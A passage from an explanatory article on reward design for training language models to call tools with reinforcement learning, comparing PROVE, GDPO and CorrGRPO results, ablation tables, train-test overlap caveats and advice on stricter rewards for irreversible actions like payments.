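| Values | The share of correct values in the calls that coverage has paired with a reference call |

The efficiency term is −0.5 × (n − B)/B when the number of calls, n, is greater than the budget, B, and 0 otherwise. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so nine calls would give −0.25. After weighting, this lowers the reward by less than 0.04, so the penalty is mild.

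By these formulas, the Lyon reference call earns 1.3, the maximum. "Lyon, France" earns 1.28 and the search for April earns 1.27. The call without a price limit earns only 0.7, because a missing argument name removes the credit for coverage and values. Leaving out the sorting order also reduces the reward to 0.7, even if the service sorts by price anyway, so a harmless omission can lower the reward by 18 times as much as searching for the wrong month.

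The small weight on values can still be enough to teach the model the right month. If half of a group's attempts search for March, half search for April and everything else is equal, GRPO divides each reward's small difference from the group's mean by an equally small standard deviation, which gives the March searches an advantage of +1 and the April searches −1. When the attempts also differ in other ways, the month has little effect on the advantage. In a group of candidates A, D, E and F, the April search gets +0.93, almost as much as the reference call's +1.03.

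Abdelaziz and colleagues added the reward term for tool names after pilot runs in which validity levelled off well before the model reliably chose the right tools. In the main runs, most of the gain in validity also came early, in the first 150 of 350 steps.

The table shows how many points Qwen3-4B's scores changed, compared with the full reward, when it was retrained with one reward term removed at a time. T-Eval, the third benchmark, scores skills such as planning, retrieving tools and following instructions.

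| Change to the reward | BFCL multi-turn | *τ²-Bench* | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| No coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| No efficiency | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| No tool names | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| No values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Efficiency without slack in the budget | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

Removing the value term lowered scores by 4.2 points on *τ²-Bench* but raised them by 1.6 on BFCL. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that, without the pressure to get arguments right, the model went back to making calls more aggressively, which helped on BFCL. A strict budget, which penalizes every call beyond the number in the reference, including extra lookups, did worse on BFCL than no penalty.

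Differences in the BFCL column may be noise, including the 6.0-point loss from removing tool names. When the researchers generated the training conversations with a different language model but kept the reward the same, Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that comparison as within noise. The same change in data moved the *τ²-Bench* score by only 0.4 points, so the evidence that the value term helps on that benchmark is stronger, although it comes from one model.

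The mixture also needs an environment to run calls in. For PROVE, that meant building 20 simulated services with 343 tools.

In return, PROVE usually did better than supervised training on the same data. Supervised training lowered the *τ²-Bench* scores of three of the four models. Qwen3-8B fell from 25.8 to 11.5 with supervised training but rose to 29.3 with PROVE. Supervised training did better in one of the 12 comparisons, scoring 22.5 to PROVE's 16.8 on BFCL with Qwen2.5-7B.

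### Does a reward for running add anything?

In PROVE, removing the validity term from a reward whose other terms compared the call with the reference hurt performance on two benchmarks and improved it on the third. In the DepthBench experiment described earlier, the benefit of an execution reward depended on whether the reward also included a schema check.

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner test in programming. They developed GDPO, a modified version of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write programs, with rewards for passing tests and for keeping answers short, then added a reward for programs that run without errors. The share of programs that failed to run fell on all four test sets. On CodeContests, it dropped from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO.

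The share of tests passed changed little. With GRPO, it changed by between −0.7 and +2.4 points, and with GDPO it fell by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. On CodeContests with GDPO, failures to run almost disappeared, while the share of tests passed went from 65.8% to 65.6%. So even alongside a reward for correct results, rewarding execution can improve execution with little or no gain in correctness. For tool calls, that would widen the gap between calls that run and calls that match the reference.

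Lowering the weight of an easy reward may not be enough to prevent this. In the same researchers' mathematics experiments, the easy reward was for short answers, and halving its weight had little effect on how often answers were too long. Giving the reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers that were too long from 0.2% to 12.3%. By analogy, a training program could reward execution only when the call uses the right tool, but none of these studies tested that.

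### When the reward is also the test

Few of these studies report exact match as a test result. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does, for three models trained on ToolRL's data with partial credit for tool names, argument names and values. The results below are the percentages of test examples in which every part was right.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.03% | 63.38% | 67.61% |
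| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 21.13% | 57.75% | 59.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.70% | 61.97% | 63.38% |

The last two columns use the same reward and differ only in how they scale it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is the square root of the sum of the covariances between its parts. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, so a part with a large range of points doesn't dominate the scaling.

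CorrGRPO multiplies GRPO's advantages for all attempts at one request by the same positive number. This can change how much each request counts relative to others, but not which of two attempts at a request gets the higher advantage. Suppose the only error is one wrong value in half the attempts at the Lyon request. If the value score is the share of correct values, CorrGRPO gives the attempts advantages of ±0.25, where GRPO gives ±1. If instead half the attempts get everything right and half get everything wrong, both methods give ±1.

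The improvement from 63.38% to 67.61% is probably only three examples, 48 correct instead of 45, because all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/71. For the other two models, the difference would be one example. The gain from training itself is much larger, at 18 examples for Qwen2.5-7B, and is better evidence that partial credit can raise the exact-match rate. After GRPO, that model scored 98% on tool names and 96% on argument names but only 77% on values, so most of its remaining errors were in the values, which execution checks least.

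But the test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, and the test measures the same agreement with the references that training rewarded. So a model that has learned only the references' wording, or their mistakes, would also score higher.

GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's exact-match rate from 50.7% to 62.0%, but it did not improve the model's average score on API-Bank, a separate benchmark where a program checks the final call by executing it. The average was 56.95% both before and after training. The model improved slightly on two parts of the benchmark and lost about six points on the third.

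Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, rose from 20% to 53% on API-Bank. This gain may be weaker evidence of a general skill than its size suggests, because the same untrained model scored 62% on this benchmark in the *ToolRL* experiments. The two set-ups may score calls differently, or the untrained model may have scored only 20% mainly because it didn't use the expected format. In that case, part of the gain came from learning the format.

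*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, a controlled study from September 2026, has the same limitation because its training reward is also its test metric. RC-GRPO nearly has it too, since its reward resembles BFCL's scoring of multi-turn tasks and its successful training examples come from the benchmark's own reference solutions. A fairer test would use references by different writers, or check the results of the calls instead of the calls themselves.

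### Choosing a reward for the task

None of these studies trained the same model with each of the five designs, so the following advice rests on judgement. Strict matching gives a weak signal early in training and penalizes valid alternatives, but looser checks let some arguments diverge from the reference.

For read-only queries, such as the search for hotels in Lyon, mistakes during use usually do little harm and wording varies a lot. A reward like MATCH's is a sensible start, since it gives no credit for the wrong tool but some for a partly right call. The main thing to add is a list of accepted values, so that "Lyon, France" earns full marks but the April search doesn't.

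Rewards for irreversible actions, such as payments, should be strict about the values that could cause harm. Under ToolRL's formula, a payment with the right amount and currency but the wrong recipient scores 1.8 out of 3. Compared with attempts that fail completely, that call would get a positive advantage. It seems better to give no reward unless at least the recipient and the amount match exactly. If the model almost never gets the whole call right, developers can give partial credit early in training, in a simulation, and gradually withdraw it.

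Exact match is worst suited to tasks with many valid paths, such as reorganising files or planning a trip, because each extra step multiplies the alternatives it rejects. For these tasks, combining a state match with a short list of required actions leaves the model the most useful freedom. The list should contain only steps that every acceptable solution needs. If it copies the reference, the reward becomes an exact match again. PROVE's results with a strict limit on the number of calls suggest that such a limit should leave room for extra lookups.
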